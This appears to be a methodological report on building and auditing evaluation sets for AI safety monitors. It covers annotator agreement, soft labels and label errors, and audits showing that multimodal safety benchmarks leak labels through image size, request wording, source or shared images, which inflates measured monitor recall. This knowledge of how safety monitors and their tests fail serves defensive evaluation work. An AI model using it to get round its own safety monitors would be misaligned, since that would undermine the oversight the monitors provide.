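*BingoGuard* instead combines seven properties, such as intention, level of detail and number of people affected, into one severity level per answer. For invasions of privacy, level 3 covers detailed instructions that target an individual and level 4 covers actionable instructions that target a group, so it is unclear where detailed instructions that target a group belong. Annotators could label the level of detail and the number of people affected separately, and a fixed rule could then calculate the severity.

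Each level also needs a rule based on something the annotator can see. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) calls an image mild if it has elements related to a harm but the connection needs interpretation, and moderate if the harm is clearly present. These definitions are easier to apply than "somewhat harmful". The company's guide should add an example from each side of every boundary and a rule for which level to choose when two seem to fit.

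*EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, has a rating procedure worth copying. All raters first scored the same eight outputs and discussed the wording of the rules, and the team discarded those scores. Two raters then judged each output without seeing each other's ratings, and a third settled any disagreement. The pairs rotated, so no two raters were paired for every output.

### Measuring agreement

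Agreement statistics should use the independent labels from before any discussion. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (raw agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It equals 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each get 10% of labels wrong, on harmful and harmless requests alike, and make their mistakes independently. They label three sets of 1,000 requests:

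| Invented counts | 50% harmful | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 410 | 90 | 18 |
| They disagree | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Both say harmless | 410 | 730 | 802 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.0% | 70.5% | 80.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

In the middle set, each annotator labels 180 requests harmful. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would say "harmful" for 0.18² of the requests and "harmless" for 0.82², so they would agree on 70.5%. They actually agree on 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705), or 0.39.

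The annotators are equally careful in all three sets, so a kappa of 0.07 doesn't show that they are worse than people who reached 0.64 on a balanced set. It is still a useful warning about the labels, because in the last set each annotator calls 108 requests harmful and only 9 of them are. Annotators, like monitors, have a false positive rate, and its effect grows as harm becomes rarer. A builder should publish the counts along with kappa so that readers can see how often annotators agreed on the rare label.

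Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is more flexible because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can also count a disagreement between mild and extreme as worse than one between mild and serious. Yin and colleagues had at least three people label each of 200 answers. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators that treats all disagreements alike, was 0.53, while ordinal alpha was 0.67. The higher alpha suggests that many of the disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

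Alpha also falls when the items vary little. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports two groups of experts who scored counselling sessions. In one, pairs of experts gave the same score 42% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. In the other, the figures were 47% and 97%. Alpha was 0.24 in the first group and 0.52 in the second. The first group scored only six sessions, and the paper attributes its lower alpha to the narrow range of quality in those sessions.

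Each dimension needs its own agreement statistic. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), chemists rated steps in making a molecule, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.13 for elegance to 0.24 for strategic value. When agreement is this low, the dataset builder can rewrite the rating rule, merge levels or drop the dimension.

Collecting more ratings is another option. If two people's ratings of the same item correlate at ρ, the average of *k* ratings has this reliability (the Spearman–Brown formula):

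reliability = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of creativity in drawing, uses this to decide how many raters to hire. In an earlier set of human ratings, the correlation was 0.39, so five ratings would give a reliability of 0.76 and eight would give 0.84. Averaging reduces random mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that all the raters share.

### Disagreement as error or as information

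Most test sets keep only one label per item, which can hide a lot of disagreement between annotators. For *Is one annotation enough?* (2022), Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues assembled ten image datasets with several annotations per image. In one well-known collection, between 4% and 100% of people saw a cat in images labelled "cat", depending on the image. For photographs of injuries to pigs' tails, an average of only 65% of annotations matched the majority, so a test set with one random annotation per image would contradict the majority on about a third of the images. Schmarje and colleagues also found that models learned better from several annotations per image.

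*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to chatbot safety. In the first part, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. In the second, 60 to 70 raters from India and the United States judged each of 990 conversations. Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations, and a "yes" to any question marked the conversation as unsafe. The dataset also records the raters' gender, ethnicity and age group, and has separate labels for the topic and the degree of harm.

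Safety experts at the company also labelled the 350 conversations. Their label differed from the raters' majority in 34% of cases. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4%. A monitor that matched the experts perfectly would therefore be 66% accurate when scored against the majority's labels.

Some of the disagreement came from careless rating. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters, for example because they worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. They acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere differences from mistakes. Comparisons between groups also depend on the measure used. Latine raters agreed with each other most by one measure, and White raters did by two others.

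One response is to treat disagreement as error and settle it. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, did this for labels that record which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Eight versions of a language model checked 4,917 labels, and for 363 of them, at least six versions disagreed with the label. Three lexicographers then judged these items independently, without knowing which sense was the existing label. A sense chosen by two of the three became the label, under a rule fixed in advance. This changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. In one of the errors, "week" in "the past week" had been labelled as seven days starting on a Sunday.

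The changed labels make up about 4% of the set. The best model is now 95.6% accurate, so the old errors were about as numerous as its remaining mistakes and could easily have decided the ranking. But the lexicographers saw only items where the models' answers differed from the old labels, so every correction moved towards a reading that some model had given, and errors that the models shared with the old labels remain. The lexicographers' Fleiss' kappa on these hard items was only 0.537. It rose when Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, so some of the disagreement came from sense distinctions too fine for experts to apply consistently.

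The other response is to keep the disagreement as information. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators systematically disagree, these shares are a far better target than any single vote. For example, in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), four people rated how close in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are, from −5 to 5. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5, and the average of 1.25 doesn't represent any of their views.

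Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition that scored predictions on such data in two ways. In the first, a system predicts the soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each answer. For unordered labels, its score is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If 60% of annotators call a request harmful and a monitor predicts 90%, the distance is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6. For ordered scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps apart the answers are. In the second, a system predicts what each annotator said, which requires a dataset with annotator identifiers.

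The choice of target can reverse a comparison. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled for whether the second follows from the first. Kohli trained one model on the majority labels and another on the soft labels. Their accuracy was similar, at 76.9% and 77.8%. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from what it should be, so lower is better:

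| Calibration error measured against | Model trained on majority labels | Model trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Soft labels | 0.090 | 0.031 |

If 62% of people choose an answer and a model gives it a probability of 62%, the model counts as underconfident in the first row. Each model does better on the kind of label it learned from, so the table can't show which target is right. Kohli checked that the soft-label model's advantage wasn't specific to the annotators it learned from by training on 80 annotators and testing against the other 20.

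Soft labels need more annotators per item than a majority vote does. Kohli found that about 10 annotators per item captured most of the improvement in matching the share of people who chose each label, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. These figures come from training models on one task and may differ elsewhere.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between a model and a deliberately worsened copy, using ratings from *DICES* and other datasets. With 5,000 *DICES* ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they assumed each conversation had a separate set of raters, and 0.045 when they accounted for the same people rating every conversation. A builder who discards annotator identifiers will therefore tend to overstate the evidence for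 a difference between models.

For measures that use soft labels, 1,000 *DICES* ratings (100 for each of ten conversations) were sometimes enough, but ten conversations can't cover the kinds of harm that a monitor has to recognise. On a set of toxic comments, one rating per comment was enough to measure accuracy. The company could get 20 ratings for a random 200 of its 2,000 requests and three for each of the rest. That is 9,400 judgements, compared with 40,000 if every request had 20.

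The two positions suit different claims. If the company says that its monitor enforces a written policy, the people who wrote the policy can settle what it means, and a label that contradicts it is an error. If the company says that users will find the assistant's behaviour acceptable, disagreement among users is part of what the evaluation should measure, and a majority vote can discard the view of a smaller group. Builders can collect data that supports both approaches. Philippov and colleagues scored models against settled labels but published every lexicographer's choice, so others can use the same items either way.

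### Wrong labels limit the measurable score

If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, a system that is always right has a measured accuracy of only 1 − *e*. Its measured recall can be much lower. Suppose 100 of 100,000 random requests are harmful, and annotators find them all but also mark 0.1% of the harmless requests as harmful. That adds about 100 wrong labels, so a perfect monitor would appear to have a recall of 50%. Rechecking every request labelled "harmful" would take only about 200 more judgements.

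*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious items, and five crowdworkers checked each one, except in the two largest sets, where they checked only a sample of the flagged items. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. In ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the items that the algorithm did not flag.

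Correcting the labels in ImageNet and one other dataset didn't change the ranking of the models. Rankings are less stable when models have similar scores or errors are more common. Stanford (2025) gives an example from later work, in which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after researchers revised a benchmark. Errors can also come from the grading rule. One benchmark marked "$5.00" as wrong because the stored answer was "$5".

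Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned 15 older benchmarks, or samples from them, for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), and call the results "platinum" benchmarks. They gave each question to several language models, inspected every question that any model got wrong, then corrected the answer or removed the question. The table shows the average number of mistakes per model on four benchmarks.

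| Benchmark | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Mistakes due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 (questions about a passage) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Many researchers had assumed that the mistakes left on such benchmarks were mostly label noise. On SQuAD2.0 and SVAMP that was largely true, but on Winograd it was not. The cleaning also exposed real faults that the noise had hidden. When the question was which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. (All the models date from January 2025 or earlier.)

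Vendrow and colleagues removed 352 of 600 questions about images, many of them presumably ambiguous. Removing ambiguous questions, like dropping the "unknown" items from Deepfake-Eval-2024, discards information about how a model handles unclear cases. A builder who wants that information has to keep those questions as a separate group.

Wrong labels are more common in "hard" test sets. If 20 of the 2,000 labels in the invented test set were wrong and the monitor judged those requests correctly, all 20 would be among its 120 apparent mistakes. A new test set made from those 120 requests would have 17% wrong labels instead of 1%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) finds this pattern in benchmarks derived from ImageNet, whose estimated label error rates are 1.7 to 5.8 times higher than ImageNet's. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), accepting corrected answers alongside the original ones raised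 the best model's accuracy on ImageNet-Hard from 42.5% to 53.0%.

Sincere disagreement between annotators also limits scores, and better labelling can't remove that limit. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least a third of the error on GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled by emotion, is irreducible. The estimate depends heavily on the statistical method, but dataset builders can at least compare each annotator with the majority of the others. This comparison would also give VLSU a fairer human ceiling.

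### Labels written by models

Language models now write many labels. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) cites an early study in which GPT-3.5 labelled more accurately than hired annotators on four of five kinds of task, at about a twentieth of the cost. Models have improved a great deal since, so the practical question is how to check their labels on a particular dataset.

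*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that needs only a modest sample with labels from several people. The tester leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the remaining people. The model passes if, after a statistical correction, it does at least as well as the person left out in more than half of these comparisons.

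Passing the test shows that the model is as good as those annotators, who may themselves label poorly. In one task in *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a model beat the person left out in all three comparisons, although its average kappa with the annotators was only 0.44. The company should therefore run the test against people who know its policy. It should also test each dimension separately, because a model might label the type of harm well and the severity badly.

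Models can also share mistakes, which a second model won't reveal. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, model judges missed almost all the wrong labels that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs. The risk is greatest when the same language model produces the labels and acts as the monitor, because this inflates the monitor's recall, just as using the monitor to find test items does.

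People should therefore check a random sample of the requests the model calls harmless, without seeing the model's labels. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model labels 20,000 requests and calls 300 of them harmful. Reviewers read all 300 and confirm them, then read 1,000 of the other 19,700. If they find one harmful request in that sample, they can estimate that the model missed about 20 in total and caught roughly 94% of the harmful requests. Because this estimate rests on a single case, the true figure could easily be below 80%, so reviewers would need to check several thousand more requests before using the labels to measure recall.

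## Checking that labels cannot be guessed from a shortcut

A test set can measure the wrong ability even if every label is correct. Suppose the company took its harmful images from a web forum and its harmless ones from employees' phones, and the phone images are much larger files. A program that reads only the file size could then guess most of the labels, and a monitor trained on images from the same two places might use the same shortcut.

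The best way to find a shortcut is to try to exploit it. The company gives a simple program one part of each item, trains it on some of the items and has it guess the labels of the rest. If the program does clearly better than always choosing the commonest label, that part gives the label away. Four such attempts come first:

| Attempt | What the program receives | When success is a problem |
|---|---|---|
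| 1. File properties | Width, height, file size and format | Always |
| 2. Text alone | The request without its image | If the score should show that the monitor uses images |
| 3. Image alone | The image without its request | If the score should show that the monitor takes the request into account |
| 4. Source | The website, batch or section that the item came from | Whenever the monitor could recognise the source |

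The fifth step is to check that no image or request appears in both the training and test sets. The sixth is to build a control set, a separate group of items arranged so that every known shortcut fails.

### Older versions of the check

Two papers from November 2026 apply checks like these to safety benchmarks with images and text, and both build on earlier work. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) cites classifiers for language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. These classifiers read only the second sentence, so they can do well only if its wording hints at the answer. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites research on visual question answering, where programs could often answer a question about an image without looking at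 it. The remedy was balanced pairs, in which the same question goes with two images that have different answers.

*VLSBench* brought the idea to multimodal safety. It counts an unsafe image-text pair as leaked if a judge would also call it unsafe from the text alone. In four earlier benchmarks, a judge model called between 31% and 91% of the pairs harmful, but fewer than 1% of the pairs in each benchmark were harmful only with the image.

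This count is weak evidence by itself, because a judge that ignored images would produce the same result on any dataset. The finding that training on text alone made models refuse these requests is stronger evidence. On one of the benchmarks, text-only training raised a model's rate of safe answers from 25.3% to 99.6%, while three kinds of training on both images and text produced rates of 96.0% to 99.9%.

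*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses text for a different purpose. It pairs each image and request with a single sentence that has the same meaning, written by a language model. A model that handles the sentence correctly but not the original can recognise the danger in words but not in the picture. The comparison is fair only if the sentence doesn't state a danger that the picture only suggests.

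### A card for each benchmark

Barrios and Barrios summarise their audit in a "Benchmark Card" with seven measured fields, which they filled in for six benchmarks using fourteen openly available models.

| Field | MSSBench chat | MSSBench robot scenes | VSCBench | ASIMOV | MOSSBench with SIUO | HoliSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from image size alone | 82.3% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 52.8% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
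| Best AUROC from the request alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| What gives the label away in the files | Image size | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Section of the dataset | Nothing found |
| Situation share | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Models that rank better than they label | 12 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 | No pairs | 13 of 14 |
| Threshold gain recovered when 50% and 10% are unsafe | 65.9%, 30.8% | 77.8%, 45.4% | 18.0%, −9.9% | −8.4%, −16.6% | 11.7%, −20.6% | 70.4%, 26.9% |
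| Controlled subset | 88 pairs | 150 pairs | None | None | 544 cases | 573 pairs |

The situation share is the fraction of the variation in a model's scores that is due to the situation, such as a particular request, after removing the effect of the label. On VSCBench it is 0.47, so about half of the remaining variation comes from some requests getting higher scores than others, whether the image is safe or unsafe. The two rows on ranking and thresholds separate how a model ranks scenes by danger from its threshold for calling a scene dangerous.

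The first three rows need little work and no new data. Barrios and Barrios used logistic regression, a simple classifier, on seven file properties, including height, file size and JPEG quality. They kept related items in the same split. For the second row, they gave the models the request without the image.

### Guessing from file properties

The chat part of MSSBench has 600 pairs of photographs. Both photographs in a pair come with the same request, but the request is dangerous with only one of them. For example, a user asks for the best camera settings for moving trains, and the photograph shows either a rail yard from above or the view of someone standing on the track.

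Barrios and Barrios found that a rule using only image size labels 82.3% of the cases correctly. The rule calls an image unsafe if its longest side is more than 640 pixels. It works because the benchmark's makers took the safe images from COCO, a standard photograph collection, and the unsafe ones from the web. When Barrios and Barrios picked the best cut-off on half of the data, they got 640 pixels in 197 of 200 random splits, and the accuracy on the other half was again 82.3%, so the cut-off was not a lucky choice.

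They also gave the benchmark to seven commercial models:

| | All 1,200 cases | Corrected split (176 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 50.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 66.5% |

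The rule's lead over Muse Spark and DeepSeek is small enough to be due to chance, so it ties with those two models and beats four others. A reader who saw only the first column might think 82% shows good judgement about dangerous scenes.

The commercial models probably didn't use image size. If they had, they would have done worse on the 212 cases in which size points to the wrong label, and none of the five models tested for this clearly did. Barrios and Barrios also added borders to make every image the same size. This hardly changed the AUROC of the two open models that ranked the scenes best, which fell from 0.859 to 0.846 and from 0.860 to 0.853. But these models had no chance to learn the cue, because they were only following an instruction to classify each scene, whereas a monitor trained on MSSBench's labels could learn it.

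The corrected split in the last column consists of 88 pairs. Barrios and Barrios kept only pairs whose images are similar in size and whose other file properties don't strongly indicate which one is unsafe. They then retrained the guessing program on the remaining pairs, as every builder of a cleaned set should. The original program had an AUROC of 0.427 on these pairs, but a low score was inevitable because they had chosen pairs on which it failed. The retrained program reached 0.597, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.383 to 0.686. A separate test that swapped labels within pairs gave a p-value of 0.043, so a weak cue probably remains. Photographic style is another possible cue, since it may also differ between COCO and the web.

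The ranking of the fourteen open models also changed on the corrected split. One model rose from thirteenth to fifth and another fell from fourth to ninth. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since 88 pairs are too few to separate models with similar scores. Among the five commercial models compared in this way, no difference of 4.5 percentage points or less was statistically clear.

A file check finds only the kinds of cue it tests for. Zhang and colleagues tested MSSBench with a classifier that used colour statistics from a standardised grid, and its AUROC was only 0.586. The grid leaves out the image's original size. Barrios and Barrios saw the same contrast in their own tests, with about 55% accuracy from tiny thumbnails and almost 80% from image dimensions. The company should therefore check both the original files and the images as the monitor receives them.

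### Guessing from the text

HoliSafe pairs the same image with both a safe and an unsafe request, so only the request can separate the two cases. One model had an AUROC of 0.914 without the image, and seven of the fourteen models did better without it than with it. Barrios and Barrios don't call this a leak, since an unsafe request is a legitimate reason to label a pair unsafe, but they argue that HoliSafe scores are weak evidence of how well a model judges images.

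In the robot part of MSSBench, which uses scenes from a household simulator, the wording of the instruction differs between the safe and the unsafe scene in 230 of the 380 pairs. This difference may let a model guess the label without using the scene. On the other 150 pairs, where the wording is identical, the fourteen models had AUROCs between 0.465 and 0.598, which is close to guessing. The best model had an AUROC of 0.715 on the whole set.

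Zhang and colleagues show that removing one shortcut can create another. They used 198 photographs from MOSSBench, each with one harmless and one harmful request, so a classifier given only the photograph has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But each request now has a fixed label, which a classifier might predict from the wording alone. To test this, they replaced each photograph with a plain grey image of the same size. A probe on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B reached an AUROC of 0.9645 without the photographs and 0.9390 with them. For the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B, the figures were 0.9360 and 0.9066.

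Deleting obviously dangerous words would not have helped. On the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 hazard words, the text-only probes still reached 0.9760 and 0.9731. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how people phrase harmless and harmful requests, such as in sentence structure.

Retraining a monitor without the request tests whether the request was useful. Replacing the request with neutral text in a finished monitor and counting changed decisions is a weaker test, because any change to the input can move a score across a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods. On VSCBench and MSSBench, replacing or swapping the requests changed 6% to 32% of a probe's decisions when they divided the data by request. Yet a new probe trained without the requests ranked the cases at least as well in 15 of 16 settings.

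### Guessing from the image

To find out how far the image fixes the label, Zhang and colleagues calculated the conditional entropy of the label given the image. This measures how uncertain the label still is once the image is known. If a share *p* of the records with a particular image are unsafe, the entropy for that image in bits is:

entropy = −*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

The dataset's figure is the average over all images, weighted by the number of records for each. It is 0 if every image always has the same label and 1 if every image is unsafe in exactly half of its records. These are the results for the five public benchmarks they audited:

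| Benchmark | Images | Images with several requests | Conditional entropy (bits) | AUROC from colour statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 1,751 | 29 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| MSSBench chat | 578 | 578 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| MOSSBench (one section) | 76 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| VLGuard | 999 | 557 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| MMSafeAware | 445 | 236 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

An image that occurs only once always has an entropy of 0, so a zero is informative only when images repeat. In MSSBench, every image occurs with several requests and always keeps the same label, so the zero reflects a real property of the benchmark. In VSCBench, only 29 images occur with more than one request, so the zero is weak evidence that the image determines the label.

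The figure of 0.99 for VLGuard must reflect how well colour statistics separate safe-looking pictures from unsafe-looking ones, not how well they predict whether a picture and a request are unsafe together. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a program that scored each VLGuard image by how often it was labelled unsafe would have an AUROC of only 0.721, because many images occur with both labels. No other image-only program can do better on the same records.

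A stronger test is whether a program can guess the labels of images it has never seen. The models in this study process the image before the request, and each position in the input can draw only on earlier positions, so the activations for the image are the same whatever the user asks. Probes on these activations predicted the labels of new images from VSCBench and MSSBench with AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.899. Zhang and colleagues conclude that every benchmark they audited has a shortcut through a single modality.

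Barrios and Barrios, however, report no such cue in VSCBench. The two papers address different questions, and the benchmark's design explains both answers. In the half of VSCBench that both papers used, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) paired the same request with similar-looking safe and unsafe images. For example, one request asks how to extract the active ingredients from "this", and the image shows either roses or poppies. The request is the same in both cases, so the image is supposed to determine the label.

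Barrios and Barrios looked for anything outside the scene that reveals the answer. In VSCBench, image size predicts the label with 51.3% accuracy and the file classifier with 53.2%, while the request doesn't help predict it. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a good score shows that a model combines the scene with what the user wants to do. It doesn't, because a probe that has never seen the request can get the same score. Recognising poppies is the intended skill when the test is about reading the scene, but it is a shortcut when the test is about combining the scene with the request. A monitor that could only recognise poppies would flag someone who asks what kind of flower is in the picture.

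The size cue in MSSBench is a shortcut for either question. It may also have helped the image-only probes there, since they were trained on MSSBench's labels. The colour test could not have detected this.

### Guessing from the source

Barrios and Barrios also audited a set that combines the benchmarks MOSSBench and SIUO. All 300 items in MOSSBench's harmless section are safe, while its 244 contrasting items and all 167 SIUO items are unsafe, so anyone who knows an item's section also knows its label.

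An item's section determines its label, but models aren't given the section name, so this matters only if the items themselves differ by source. They do here, because 13 of the 14 models gave the unsafe SIUO items lower risk scores on the whole than the unsafe MOSSBench items. A model's result on the combined set therefore depends partly on how many items come from each source. Removing SIUO leaves a "controlled subset" of 544 cases, but the problem remains because the section still determines the label.

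The company could easily make the same mistake by taking its harmful requests from user reports and its harmless ones from ordinary logs. It should take both kinds from each source. If a source has only one kind, the company should report the results for that source separately.

### Images shared between training and test

The same image can occur in the training and test sets with different requests, and a split by request does not prevent this. When Zhang and colleagues split MSSBench by request, 702 of its 1,200 records (58.5%) shared an image with a record on the other side. In VSCBench the share was 2.0%. (Only about 40% of the MSSBench records were outside the training set, so the 58.5% must include training records as well as the ones that reuse their images.)

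The experiment compared two monitors based on Qwen3-VL. One is a probe on the activations that the model produces anyway while it reads a request. The other runs the model a second time with safety instructions and puts a probe on the result. Both monitors' thresholds were set for a target false positive rate of 5%.

| Recall on MSSBench | Split by request | Split by image |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on existing activations | 88.0% | 29.9% |
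| Probe after a second run with safety instructions | 76.1% | 55.8% |

Splitting the data by request inflated recall and reversed the ranking of the monitors. A company that relied on this split would have picked the monitor that misses 70% of unsafe cases that contain new images.

Remembering is easy in MSSBench because an image never changes its label. A table of file sizes in bytes was enough to recover every held-out label, since the 578 images have 578 different sizes. (The paper's supplement describes this test as one in which no image was in both training and test, but a table of unique sizes could not have worked on unseen images.)

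Shared images can also lower a score. When a pair has one photograph and two requests, splitting the data by request puts the harmless record in the training set and the harmful one in the test set, or the reverse. A probe that learns to link the photograph to its training label then predicts the wrong label in the test set. Image-only probes on Qwen3-VL had AUROCs of 0.11 to 0.29, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

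The remedy is to link all records that share an image or belong to the same pair, including those linked through a third record, and keep each linked group on one side of the split. Both papers found 278 such groups in MSSBench chat. Checking for exact copies misses cropped or resaved images, because their files differ. Since the monitor's attackers crop images on purpose, the company should also search for near-duplicates.

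### A control that defeats one-modality rules

When two examples differ only in the image or only in the request, a model can use the part that differs as a clue to the label. Zhang and colleagues removed both shortcuts by pairing each of two scenes with each of two requests in every group of their control set. One request asks for help with an action, and the other only asks for a description of the picture.

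| | Request to describe | Request to act |
|---|---|---|
| Safe scene | Safe | Safe |
| Hazardous scene | Safe | Unsafe |

They built 600 such groups, or 2,400 records, from MSSBench's scenes and action requests, and added eight standard requests for a description. The conditional entropy is 0.5 bits, the average of 0 for safe scenes and 1 for hazardous scenes.

The first measure, group ranking, is the share of groups in which the unsafe record gets the highest of the four scores. An image-only rule must give the same score to both records with the hazardous scene, so the unsafe record can at best tie for first place. If ties are broken at random, it comes first at most half the time. A text-only rule must also give the same score to both records with the request to act, so it has the same limit of 1/2.

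The second measure is the AUROC over all records pooled together. Two thirds of the safe records show a safe scene, and a perfect image-only rule scores an unsafe record above them every time. The other third show a hazardous scene. These are the same scenes as in the unsafe records, so an image-only rule wins half of these comparisons on average. The limit is therefore:

AUROC ≤ 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, or about 0.833

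The same argument applies to a text-only rule, since two thirds of the safe records have a request to describe and one third have a request to act. The best one-modality probes reached this limit almost exactly. Group ranking is a clearer measure than pooled AUROC on this control, because a probe can reach a pooled AUROC of 0.83 using only one modality.

These are the results for group ranking:

| | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
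|---|---|---|
| Limit for one modality | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Joint probe, intermediate layer | 0.958 | 0.930 |
| Separate activations combined, intermediate layer | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| Joint probe, deepest layer tested | 0.831 | 0.556 |
| Separate activations combined, deepest layer tested | 0.859 | 0.803 |

The joint probe reads the model's activations after the model has processed the image and the request together. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on the image and the request separately, then gave a probe the two sets of activations concatenated. This concatenation baseline did almost as well as the joint probe, although the model never processed the two inputs together.

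A rule could identify the unsafe record by adding one point for a hazardous scene and one for a request to act, because only that record would get both points. The control shows that the activations contain information about both the scene and the request, but it doesn't require the model to work out what they mean together.

A stricter control would need two images and two requests, with the unsafe combinations in opposite corners of the two-by-two grid. For example, one photograph could show a medical bracelet for a peanut allergy and the other a bracelet for a milk allergy, while the requests are for a peanut snack and a cheese snack. Each image and each request then appears in one unsafe combination and one safe one. If a rule adds a score for the image to a score for the request, the scores of the two unsafe combinations add up to the same total as those of the two safe ones, so the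 rule can't rank both unsafe combinations above both safe ones.

The control also has weaknesses that come from its source material. Its scenes come from MSSBench, where unsafe images are usually larger. A rule that gives one point for a large image and one for a request to act would rank the unsafe record first in about 82% of groups, with ties broken at random. This rule uses both modalities but doesn't require understanding the content of either. There is no evidence that the probes used such a rule, but the colour statistics that Zhang and colleagues used to screen the scenes would not have revealed the size cue. A probe could also learn to recognise the eight standard descriptions, and Zhang and colleagues did not test new wordings. After building a control set, the company should repeat the first four attempts on it and also try combinations of the cues those attempts use.

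### Ranking a danger and labelling it

A system can fail a test that has no shortcuts either because it doesn't rank the more dangerous scene higher, or because it ranks the scenes correctly but its threshold is in the wrong place. In the train example, the small model Qwen3.5-2B gave the view from above an 8.5% chance of being unsafe and the view from the track 26.9%. It ranked the two correctly but labelled both safe because its threshold was 50%.

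Barrios and Barrios separate the two by comparing the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly with the share of images that it labels correctly. Random scores would give 50% for both, so chance alone creates no gap between them. They then divide the gap into three parts:

| MSSBench chat | Qwen3.5-2B | LFM2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| Images labelled correctly | 69.8% | 72.8% |
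| Gap (points) | 18.2 | 16.7 |
| Part that the best single threshold would remove | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Part due to overlapping scores | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Part due to order that holds only within pairs | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Some safe images score higher than some unsafe ones, so every threshold makes mistakes. A gap between accuracy on pairs and accuracy on single images is normal, since choosing the riskier of two scenes is easier than judging one alone. The rest of the gap comes from requests that score high with both of their images or low with both. A model may rank each pair correctly even though the safe image in one pair scores higher than the unsafe image in another.

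The threshold part also depends on the wording of the instruction. For Qwen3.5-2B, it ranged from 1.5 to 10.3 points across three rewordings with the same meaning. A difference of a few points between two models' accuracies may therefore come from the prompt's wording.

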